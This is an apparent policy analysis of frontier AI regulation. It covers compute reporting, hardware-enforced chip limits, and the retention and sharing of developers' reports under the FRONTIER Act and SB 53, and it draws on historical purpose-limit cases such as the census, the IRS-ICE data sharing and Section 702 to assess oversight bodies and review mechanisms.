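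The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require the training reports. The identity checks were also based on a cybersecurity order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive them without a new statute. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any of the state frontier laws requires cloud providers to report their customers.

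### Rules built into chips

Another way to protect small users is to have the hardware check compliance, so that nobody has to send records to a regulator. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, secure processor that controls everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip.

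The secure processor could enforce a limit on the total FLOP in a training run, or prove a run's compliance with a rule without revealing the model or its data. Anyone could inspect its software, and it couldn't secretly send information to a regulator. A chip could work with no outside connection.

Officials could later send the chips stricter rules. The design might require an update every three months or so, and a chip that missed one would stop working. To guard against this danger, Petrie and colleagues suggest that several independent parties would have to sign each update, and that an owner could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules. Those rules might do nothing but limit how many chips can work together as a cluster.

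If the limit were 256 chips as fast as the H100, a cluster of that size would need about 42 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A small laboratory could accept that limit and ignore every later rule. Regulators, however, could never tighten the rule on those chips, even if better algorithms made a 256-chip cluster dangerous. Someone might also find a way to train one model across many small clusters.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the technology to take several years to develop and weren't sure how secure it would be. They were building a prototype for less than $5,000 a unit, but it wasn't meant to meet all their security requirements. On that schedule, legislators in late 2026 should not write a law that depends on such chips. Companies already use confidential computing, a simpler technique that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip works on it, but it does not by itself limit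 training.

### Who can read the reports, and for how long

Until such tools exist, a frontier rule will produce records, and the FRONTIER Act has few limits on what happens to them. It would require developers to keep information they redact from published reports for at least five years, and audit reports for as long as they have a frontier model in use, plus five years. Assessments by licensed verifiers also have a five-year minimum. These periods make sense for investigating an accident, but the bill sets no maximum and no date by which the government must delete its own copies.

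The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to limit incident reports and risk summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". But any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, and the bill doesn't limit what a state may do with its copy. An attorney general could use an incident report as evidence in an unrelated consumer protection case. The bill has no equivalent of the June draft's limits on reusing what developers share. A limit on how every recipient may use the reports would be a stronger safeguard than a limit on who may read them.

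Protection from public-records requests is also uneven. The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but these cover only very large developers. A start-up's incident report would depend on the general exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information, whereas SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law. The federal bill's exemption doesn't extend to state public-records laws, so a state attorney general's copy of an assessment might be open to requests under that state's law.

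More secrecy would protect companies but make it harder for the public to notice when officials widen a rule. From 2028, the Under Secretary would publish, or at least send to Congress and the President, a yearly report with anonymous, combined information on incidents. With only a handful of developers, the report would either contain very little information or make the company involved easy to identify. Outsiders would see audit reports only after the developers had redacted them. Federal and state officials, but not members of the public, could ask the Under Secretary to review an excessive redaction in the verifiers' assessments. A provisional emergency order could also suspend a model for weeks without being published, although Congress would receive a copy within three days.

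A regulator could show whether the rule was spreading, without exposing anyone's secrets, by publishing the number of developers in each tier, how many were new, how often it asked for additional information, and which other agencies received reports. If cloud providers had to report customers, it could also publish how many customers they reported and the smallest amount of compute involved. The FRONTIER Act would require a public list of large developers but no count of smaller ones, even though that count would be the clearest sign of whether the rule had moved beyond the frontier.

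## Whether purpose limits on government data have held

Officials have often promised people, in some cases decades ago, that the government would use their data for only one purpose. Whether these promises held depended mostly on what the law allowed. Officials who used data for a new purpose could usually cite a statute that permitted it, or that they believed did.

### A pension number that became an identity number

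The US Social Security Board began issuing numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings for their pensions. From 1946 the cards carried the words "For Social Security purposes – not for identification", but the notice had no legal force. President Roosevelt had already told federal agencies in 1943 to use the number whenever they set up a new numbering system for individuals. Few did until computers made a shared number convenient. The tax authorities adopted it in the early 1960s and the armed forces a few years later. The notice disappeared from new cards in 1972.

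Congress tried to slow the spread of Social Security number use with the Privacy Act of 1974, which barred government agencies from denying people benefits for refusing to give their number. But the ban exempted uses required by federal statute and older systems that already demanded the number. Two years later, Congress let states require it for taxes, welfare, driver's licenses and vehicle registration.

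Officials or legislators openly decided on nearly all of these uses. Congress never voted to create a national identity number, but the country ended up with something close to one because each extension seemed small and practical.

### Census answers in wartime

Before the 1940 census, President Roosevelt assured the public that nobody could be harmed by answering it. The law made it a crime for census workers to disclose individual answers. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, down to the block in some cities. The Army used the counts to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the government imprisoned about 120,000 people. The counts contained no names, so the bureau could argue that it had obeyed the law.

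In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, an emergency statute that let the Commerce Secretary give census records to other agencies for war work. That power lapsed in 1947. The Census Bureau long maintained that it had never released names, but in 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson published documents showing that in 1943 it had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

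The criminal penalty did not prevent either use. It could deter a clerk from leaking a form, but it didn't cover tables without names, and Congress could override it.

### Exceptions that were there from the start

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020 to record which phones had been near each other, and ministers said the data was only for tracing Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could also obtain it for criminal investigations. The country's criminal procedure code gave police a general power to demand data, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. Police had already used the data in a murder case. The minister responsible for the app admitted he hadn't thought of the code when he gave his assurance.

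By then nearly four in five residents had joined the program. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison. The new law was stricter than the old code but looser than the original promise. When the government wound the program down, it said it had deleted the data except for records from the murder case.

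The US Privacy Act contains a broad exception. An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them, but not if the disclosure is a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses. It has to publish each new one and take comments for 30 days, but it doesn't need approval from Congress or a court.

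The exception's reach depends on what "compatible" means. Many agencies list law enforcement referrals as a routine use for any record that suggests someone has broken the law, whatever the agency's own work is. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the old purpose and the new one. That test limits sharing, but a court can apply it only after someone notices the disclosure and sues. An AI law that let its regulator share reports for "compatible" purposes would have the same problem.

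### Tax addresses for immigration officers

Tax records have much stronger protection. In 1976, after the Watergate scandal, Congress made them confidential by default and listed the exceptions in section 6103 of the tax code. One exception lets the IRS give some information to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal investigation unrelated to tax.

The IRS long held that this exception didn't cover requests for an address alone. In 2017 it said it had no authorization to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which mattered to the many immigrants without legal status who file tax returns. In April 2025 the IRS changed its position and signed an agreement to give ICE the addresses of people under criminal investigation for staying after a final deportation order.

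*Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026), decided in February, was the first appeals ruling on the agreement. The court found that the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address in response to a valid request. The 2017 assurance had rested on the agency's older reading of the statute, which the text didn't support. Citing *Loper Bright*, the court gave that reading little weight. Because judges now interpret statutes for themselves, people can't rely on an agency's generous reading of a privacy law.

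The IRS then broke the law anyway by carrying out the agreement carelessly. ICE sent a file on about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). A single ICE employee received them all. The law requires a request to include the taxpayer's address, but in about 90% of these cases the IRS matched only names and taxpayer numbers. Some of ICE's address entries contained the words "Unknown Address", and the IRS checked the address field only for a five- or nine-digit number.

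In November 2025 a district court blocked the IRS from sharing more taxpayer data with ICE. Its *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025) also faulted the IRS for abandoning a policy of strict confidentiality without a reasoned explanation. In February 2026 a Massachusetts court barred ICE from using the addresses it already had. The appeals court in Washington upheld the first injunction on 8 September. The administration complained that the injunction hindered law enforcement, and the court replied that this was "a gripe with Congress" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The judges also warned of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for officials who willfully break the confidentiality law (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*).

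The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order. At a hearing on 7 October, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

The two Washington rulings still let ICE ask the IRS for addresses, but only case by case. An official working on the investigation must supply an address for the person and explain why the information is relevant. These requirements limit the scale of sharing more than its purpose. If one officer could properly investigate 200 such cases a year, a request covering 1.28 million people would take 6,400 officers a year. The requirements therefore offer considerable protection, but the courts enforced them only after the IRS had shared more than 47,000 addresses.

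### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702, the surveillance power that lapsed in June 2026, allowed agencies to target only foreigners abroad, but the FBI could search the collected communications for a particular American's messages without a warrant. Court-approved procedures let the FBI search for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as for foreign intelligence, without any change to the law.

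| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | All searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 without repeats | Both methods |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once; some searches missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once; some searches missing |

The first two totals that include repeats come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for a warrant requirement. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the 2022 figure without repeats, and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the later ones. The FBI's later figures cover years running from December to November.

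A purpose limit written into law does little if the software doesn't apply it. The FBI's systems used to include section 702 data in searches unless an agent opted out. After the bureau made agents opt in instead, searches of that data fell by about 94% in a year, their largest fall. Many of the earlier searches had probably happened because nobody changed the default setting.

Congress tightened the rules in 2024, generally banning searches made only to find evidence of a crime and requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for information about an American. According to ODNI, the FBI still ran 1,081 crime-only searches in 2025, all under an exception for evidence that the government must preserve or disclose in legal cases. From 2023 through 2025, the FBI did not use section 702 data as the basis for opening any criminal investigation of an American that was unrelated to national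 security.

The recent totals could be too high or too low. If an agent runs a batch of 50 searches and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. But the totals leave out searches made with a filter that let agents pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target. The FBI hadn't treated these as searches, so it kept no count of them, and the Justice Department couldn't check whether they were justified. The department learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI didn't switch it off until early 2025.

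Officials and critics disagree about how much this matters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, summarizes a report by the federal privacy board that found 98.5% compliance with the newest rules, and notes that the FBI now records use of the filter. But The American Prospect (2026) reports that the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer their filter tools, in an opinion that was still classified in May. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports the Justice Department inspector general's conclusion that the widespread improper searches appeared to have ended. The inspector general drew on oversight reports from the FBI and the Justice Department, which do not reliably capture unlogged searches.

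The decline is probably still real. Opting in, getting approval and facing an audit all make searches harder to do, and FBI staff told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" made some colleagues reluctant to search at all.

The law that restricted the FBI's searches also widened the purpose of the surveillance by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025, after rejecting an earlier version because the rules for handling Americans' information weren't strict enough.

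### Two limits that lasted

Census confidentiality recovered after the war. Title 13, the census law that Congress codified in 1954, lets the bureau use individual answers only for statistics and lets only sworn staff see them. An employee who discloses them faces up to five years in prison. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that another agency could demand the copies of census forms that companies kept in their files. Congress protected those copies the following year.

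The limit has also survived direct challenges. In 1980, FBI agents arrived with a search warrant at a census office in Colorado Springs, and a census worker held them off until senior officials settled the matter without releasing anything confidential. In 2010, the Justice Department said the Patriot Act had not overridden Title 13. As of 2025, the protections remained in force, and there was no known release of identifiable answers to an enforcement agency under the postwar law.

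The protection still doesn't cover statistics about groups, the kind of data the Army used in 1942. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave customs officials tables showing where people of Arab ancestry lived. The figures were already public and sharing them was legal, but it alarmed Arab Americans, and the bureau tightened its rules for such requests.

Germany has charged trucks by the kilometer on its motorways since 2005, using satellite positioning and roadside cameras. The toll law allows officials to use the resulting data only to run and enforce the toll. It also bars anyone from handing over, using or seizing the data under any other law. Legislators made this ban explicit after a local court in 2003 let police obtain toll data about a stolen truck.

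Over several years, a truck driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles on German motorways, and the police weren't allowed to search the toll records for him. They set up their own license plate readers, compared the results with mobile phone data and caught him in 2013. The head of the federal criminal police had called for access to toll data, but the ban was still in the law in 2025. The ban made the investigation harder but didn't stop the police from tracking drivers, since they built a second system to do it.

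### Why these two held

Criminal penalties can't be the whole explanation, because the 1940 census and the tax code had them too. These penalties work best against an employee who acts alone. An official who follows an agency's approved procedure, as IRS staff did in 2025, can argue that any violation wasn't willful.

Putting a separate institution in charge of data helps purpose limits hold if that institution has its own reason to refuse other uses. The Census Bureau needs people to answer its questions honestly, so it has a reason to stop other agencies from using the answers against them. The FBI had no such reason to protect section 702 data, because it was the agency that wanted to search it. The IRS also depends on public trust, but it still gave way once the administration's priorities changed.

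The clearest difference is that both laws that lasted address demands for data made under other laws. The German statute expressly prohibits such demands, and Title 13 protects even the copies companies keep in their own files. Singapore's ministers made their promise without checking whether another statute contradicted it. The FRONTIER Act has such a clause for emergency orders but not for the reports developers file.

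Early deletion reduces what officials can find, even if a legal limit fails. TraceTogether phones erased contact data after 25 days, so police could never search years of someone's contacts. Germany's toll system immediately deletes images of vehicles that owe no toll, which keeps most private cars out of the records. The census shows that a limit can last without deletion, since the government keeps the answers and opens them to the public after 72 years. But a limit on records kept that long has to hold through many changes of government.

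Not collecting the data at all is safer still. Germany's official Covid-19 app compared contacts on people's own phones, so there was no central list of who had met whom for officials to misuse. Luca, a private app, stored encrypted records of visits to restaurants and other places, which health offices could unlock. The law limited those records to contact tracing, but in late 2021 police in Mainz obtained some through the local health office while investigating a death near a restaurant. Prosecutors later apologized and admitted that they had no legal basis for using the data.

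### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases can't show how often purpose limits fail, because failures are much more likely than ordinary compliance to make the news. Suppose a government holds 1,000 sets of records with purpose limits and breaks the limit on 50 of them. If reporters cover 30 of those failures but only three of the 950 successes, about 91% of the reported cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 5%.

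Secrecy creates an error in the other direction, because some limits that seem to have held may have failed undetected. Researchers took 64 years to prove that the Census Bureau had released names in 1943, and FBI agents had been making filter searches for an unknown period before the Justice Department found out.

A researcher could get a better estimate by listing every government database created in a given year, with its stated purpose, and tracing what happened to each one. Agencies would need to keep records of who used the data and why, because without them even a careful study would miss the failures that officials had most reason to hide.

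## Independent reviewers and required evaluations

Records of how officials use a power do little good unless someone examines them. Legislators can appoint a standing outside reviewer with access to secret files, require an agency to evaluate its own rule, or order a report from an audit office. None of these reviewers can change a rule, so their influence depends on who appoints them, what they can see, and what officials must do with their findings.

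| Review | Who carries it out | What they can see | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Five members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms | Agencies' records, including classified ones | Reports to Congress, which must list proposals that went ahead against the board's advice |
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | One person, whom the Home Secretary appoints | Secret files, in practice | The Home Secretary must put each annual report before Parliament |
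| Section 610, US Regulatory Flexibility Act | The agency that wrote the rule | Its own records and public comments | A decision to keep, amend or rescind the rule |
| Article 112, EU AI Act | The European Commission | Information it requests from member states | Reports to Parliament and Council, with proposed amendments if needed |
| Section 7, FRONTIER Act | GAO, Congress's audit office | Federal agencies' records | Under a general statute, a written reply to any recommendation made to an agency head |

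### The American oversight board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its best-known report, from January 2014, examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board found, by three votes to two, that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the program. It also found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

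Congress ended bulk collection the next year, but the board was only partly responsible. Edward Snowden had already exposed the program, and section 215 was about to expire, so legislators had to act. When they renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, the board had no members to warn them. The Federation of American Scientists wrote during that period that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". The Senate confirmed the independent board's first chairman in May 2013, a month before Snowden's first disclosures. The confirmation took almost a year and a half and passed by 53 votes to 45, according to the Federation's *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2013).

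In July 2014, however, the board found that the core of section 702, which covers foreigners abroad, was lawful and valuable, and suggested ten changes. By the board's own count in early 2016, officials had adopted or taken steps toward all 22 recommendations in its two reports. That is an impressive record, although officials had left the most important recommendation, ending bulk collection, to Congress.

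### Firings and the quorum

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats after they refused to resign, as The Record's *Democrat members of US surveillance watchdog fired after refusing to resign* reported. Only the Republican Beth Williams remained, and the board needs three members for official business. Without a quorum it can't open or close a project, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* said, for example, that the board could no longer issue a report on facial recognition at airports that it had been working on for several years.

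The board had lost its quorum before. In early 2017, departing members hurried to finish several classified reports before they left, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). The Senate restored the quorum in 2018 by confirming three members, as the trade group CCIA noted. The board has lacked a quorum for more than two-fifths of the time since January 2008, including the years when it had no members. Presidents of both parties let this happen, mostly by being slow to nominate people.

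Two of the three dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law creating the board doesn't expressly stop a president from firing members. But in May 2025 a federal judge inferred such a limit from the board's design as a nonpartisan, expert body, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Otherwise, the judge wrote, members would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a related case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

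In that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court ruled in June 2026 that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It reasoned that the commission exercises executive power by writing binding regulations, judging cases and filing lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The oversight board does none of these things, so its former members can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. They still have to persuade the court that the statute implies a protection from removal that it doesn't state.

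The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when James urged the court to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). Birle reported that an appeals panel was weighing the removal of members from two little-known boards that week (*DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, 2026).

Even a victory would probably not revive the oversight board. Under the 2025 order from the U.S. District Court (2025), LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could serve only until January 2026. LeBlanc and Williams would make two members, one short of a quorum. The President would have to nominate someone else, and he has shown little enthusiasm for such bodies. By July 2026 he had also removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, as described by Blacksberg (2026), in *What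 is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*

Meanwhile the oversight board's staff kept publishing under a policy the full board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. In April 2026, less than three weeks before section 702 was due to expire, the staff issued a report that largely praised it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report's warning that the FBI could miss threats if agents searched too rarely for information about Americans. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups told people to disregard the report.

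The staff's conclusion has some support, since the full board also found section 702 valuable in 2014. But members of a full board can publish dissents, as two did that year over phone records. Readers of the 2026 report can't tell which of its conclusions other members would have disputed, and this matters most just before a vote on renewal.

The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the ways Congress could still limit a president's control of an agency. These rules can restrain a regulator, which has to act to use its powers, but they work badly for a watchdog, because the officials it watches may be content for it to do nothing. A president who wants less scrutiny can dismiss members and leave their seats empty.

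### The British reviewer

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is one part-time lawyer with a high security clearance, so the office does not need a quorum. The post can still fall vacant, as it did for about seven months from October 2018. While it was vacant, Parliament finished passing a law that lets police stop people at ports without suspicion to look for hostile activity by foreign states.

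Reviewers have also struggled to stop the spread of powers they could see the police misusing. Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police search people without suspicion anywhere in an authorized area, and they did so more than 200,000 times in 2008–09. Lord Carlile, then the reviewer, criticized the power's overuse in several annual reports and complained in 2009 that officers were stopping people whom nobody could realistically suspect of terrorism. The government suspended the power only in 2010, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it.

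Carlile's successors, David Anderson and Jonathan Hall, had mixed results.

| Advice | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Make bans on terrorist groups expire after a set period (Anderson) | Refused |
| Narrow the legal definition of terrorism (Anderson, 2014) | Refused |
| Require some suspicion before prolonged detention at ports (Anderson) | Refused, though Parliament cut the maximum from nine hours to six |
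| Have judges authorize interception warrants (Anderson, 2015) | Partly accepted; a minister and a judge must both approve |
| Don't widen the definition of terrorism after the Southport murders, but create an offense of planning a mass killing (Hall, March 2025) | Accepted |
| Create a power to act against bodies backed by hostile states, similar to a terrorism ban (Hall, May 2025) | Accepted |

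The advice on bans deals with the problem closest to scope drift. Anderson reported in 2013 that as many as 14 banned groups no longer met the legal test for a ban. Expiry dates on bans would have made ministers check each group, but ministers preferred to wait for groups to apply for removal, which few do. Officials therefore knew that the list included groups that shouldn't have been on it, but largely left it unchanged.

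These few prominent examples can't establish a rate, but ministers seem more willing to accept advice that gives them a new power than advice that takes one away. Hall's advice after Southport is a real case of restraint, because the Prime Minister had publicly suggested that the law might have to change. A reviewer who can offer a narrower alternative is more likely to stop a broad change to the law.

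The reviewer's approval also makes a power easier to defend. Anderson's 2015 report supported keeping bulk interception, and his 2016 follow-up found a proven case for three of the four bulk powers he examined. His judgment deserved weight because he had seen secret evidence that most critics had not. But anyone who appoints a reviewer in the hope of shrinking a power should expect some reviews to strengthen it.

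### Agencies that evaluate their own rules

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires federal agencies to review rules that significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses and other small organizations. Agencies must review each rule within ten years of issuing it and consider complaints, overlap with other rules and changes in technology. This requirement looks well suited to catching a rule that has come to cover small firms.

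Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small organizations, but it could miss a frontier AI rule that spreads to small firms later. GAO found in 1999 that agencies disagreed about which rules the requirement covered. Some considered a rule's effect on small organizations when they issued it, and others considered its effect when the review was due. A rule for frontier developers affects almost no small firms at first, so an agency using the earlier date could skip the review even after the rule had reached hundreds of them. The section also applies only to regulations, so it would not cover a threshold that Congress wrote into a statute.

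Nobody publishes a government-wide completion rate for section 610 reviews, but in 2007 GAO examined nine agencies and counted more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds over about six years. Section 610 reviews most often led to no change, while reviews that agencies chose to do led to action more often. In 2014 GAO looked at 246 reviews that agencies completed under an order from President Obama, and more than 90% led agencies to revise, clarify or remove regulatory text.

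That contrast is weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews than it might seem. Agencies could choose which rules to review under Obama's order, and they picked ones they already wanted to change. Section 610 selects rules by age and effect, so it includes some that work well and others that an agency would rather not reopen. A low rate of change could mean that the rules are sound or that the reviews were cursory.

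Britain and the EU have similar trouble completing reviews. British ministers must normally include in any new regulation that affects business a promise to review it within five years. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks these post-implementation reviews, has estimated that departments complete fewer than half of those due. Most of the published reviews recommend keeping the regulation. The political scientists Ellen Mastenbroek and Stijn van Voorst found that the European Commission had evaluated fewer than half of the major EU laws they checked from the early 2000s. It is harder to establish how many of those evaluations led to changes in the law.

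In all three systems, a rule normally stays in force when its review is missed. The $10,000 cash-reporting limit also stayed in force while the Treasury's study of it was overdue, and banks kept filing reports.

### Article 112 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out several reviews of the EU's AI law: a yearly check of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, a report by August 2028 on possible extensions, and an evaluation of the whole act by August 2029. The last two repeat every four years. The text that the Council of the European Union published in July 2026 amended dozens of other articles but not this one.

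Several of the review questions favor expanding the law. In its 2028 report, the Commission must consider "extending existing area headings or adding new area headings" to the high-risk list, but it is not told to consider removing any. In another report, it must assess whether the AI Office, which enforces much of the act, has enough powers and resources. The Commission also enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so it will partly be judging whether to expand its own role. However, it must also report how many companies have entered the market and how many are small or medium-sized. A sharp drop would suggest that the law was burdening the wrong firms.

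The first yearly check under the EU AI Act came late, and there was little to examine. The act took effect in August 2024, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months later. Officials had consulted member governments in May and June 2025, before anyone could enforce the bans and before the high-risk rules applied. Most governments at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine governments confirmed this in writing. They wanted to wait for some practical experience.

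EU legislators added two bans in July 2026, raising the total from eight to ten, according to the independent online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*. They may have had good reasons, but the review did not stop them, even though most of the governments consulted for it had favored leaving the list unchanged a year earlier.

Article 112 doesn't mention the 10^25 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission has a separate duty to amend that figure when it becomes outdated, but no date by which it must check. The nearest deadline is for a report on its power to make the amendment, due by about November 2028. That power lasts five years from August 2024, then continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects by about May 2029.

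The evaluation of the whole act, which will be the fullest account of how the law has worked, is due on 2 August 2029, just after that renewal. Parliament and the Council will therefore have to decide, before the evaluation is due, whether to let the Commission keep control of the threshold. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run will by then be about 3,000 times as large as when the act took effect, so this timetable would suit a law on slower-changing products such as machinery much better.

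### What the FRONTIER Act would have GAO study

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require GAO to report every year on the market for licensed verifiers. GAO would count the verifiers, judge whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence from the AI industry. These checks are sensible because a verifier that depends on a few rich clients may hesitate to criticize them.

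GAO would not have to report how many developers the act covers, how many of them are small, or what officials do with incident reports. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years and the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, but would have to publish a decision only on the thresholds. Nobody outside the Commerce Department would have a standing duty to check whether the law had spread beyond frontier development.

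California has a similar imbalance. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy, and officials can verify what companies say about their risks. A state department reviews the law's definitions each year, and this review is the main check on the law's reach.

Congress could fix the federal gap by adding a few questions to GAO's report. GAO is part of the legislative branch. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, through impeachment or a joint resolution. *Slaughter* concerned executive branch officers, so it doesn't give a president the same easy way to remove GAO's head. Agency heads must reply in writing within 180 days to recommendations that GAO addresses to them. Agencies have typically carried out about three-quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, though many of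 these concern routine management and don't threaten anyone's powers.

A standing reviewer with security clearance could read the evidence for an emergency order within days, while an audit office that reports once a year is too slow to check one. Congress could place the reviewer in the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as well, and require the reviewer to tell the relevant committees if an order rested on weak evidence.

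### Consequences for a missed review

The strongest way to make an agency review a rule is to have the rule expire if it doesn't. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation in January 2021 under which most of its rules would have expired unless it reviewed them on schedule. A California county and several health groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the regulation before it took effect and repealed it in 2022, partly because the reviews would have taken staff away from other work and useful rules might have lapsed by accident.

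Automatic expiry also lets officials end a rule they dislike by not reviewing it. An administration could end safety frameworks for frontier developers this way without ever having to explain why.

A better penalty for a late evaluation would be to stop the regulator from expanding its rules. Until it published the evaluation, it could keep enforcing existing duties but could not add reporting requirements, request new kinds of information or lower a threshold. Large developers would gain nothing from the delay, and small ones would face no new demands in the meantime. The regulator might respond with a hurried review that examined very little, so the law should list the figures each evaluation must contain, starting with the number of developers covered and how many were new, and have GAO check those figures.
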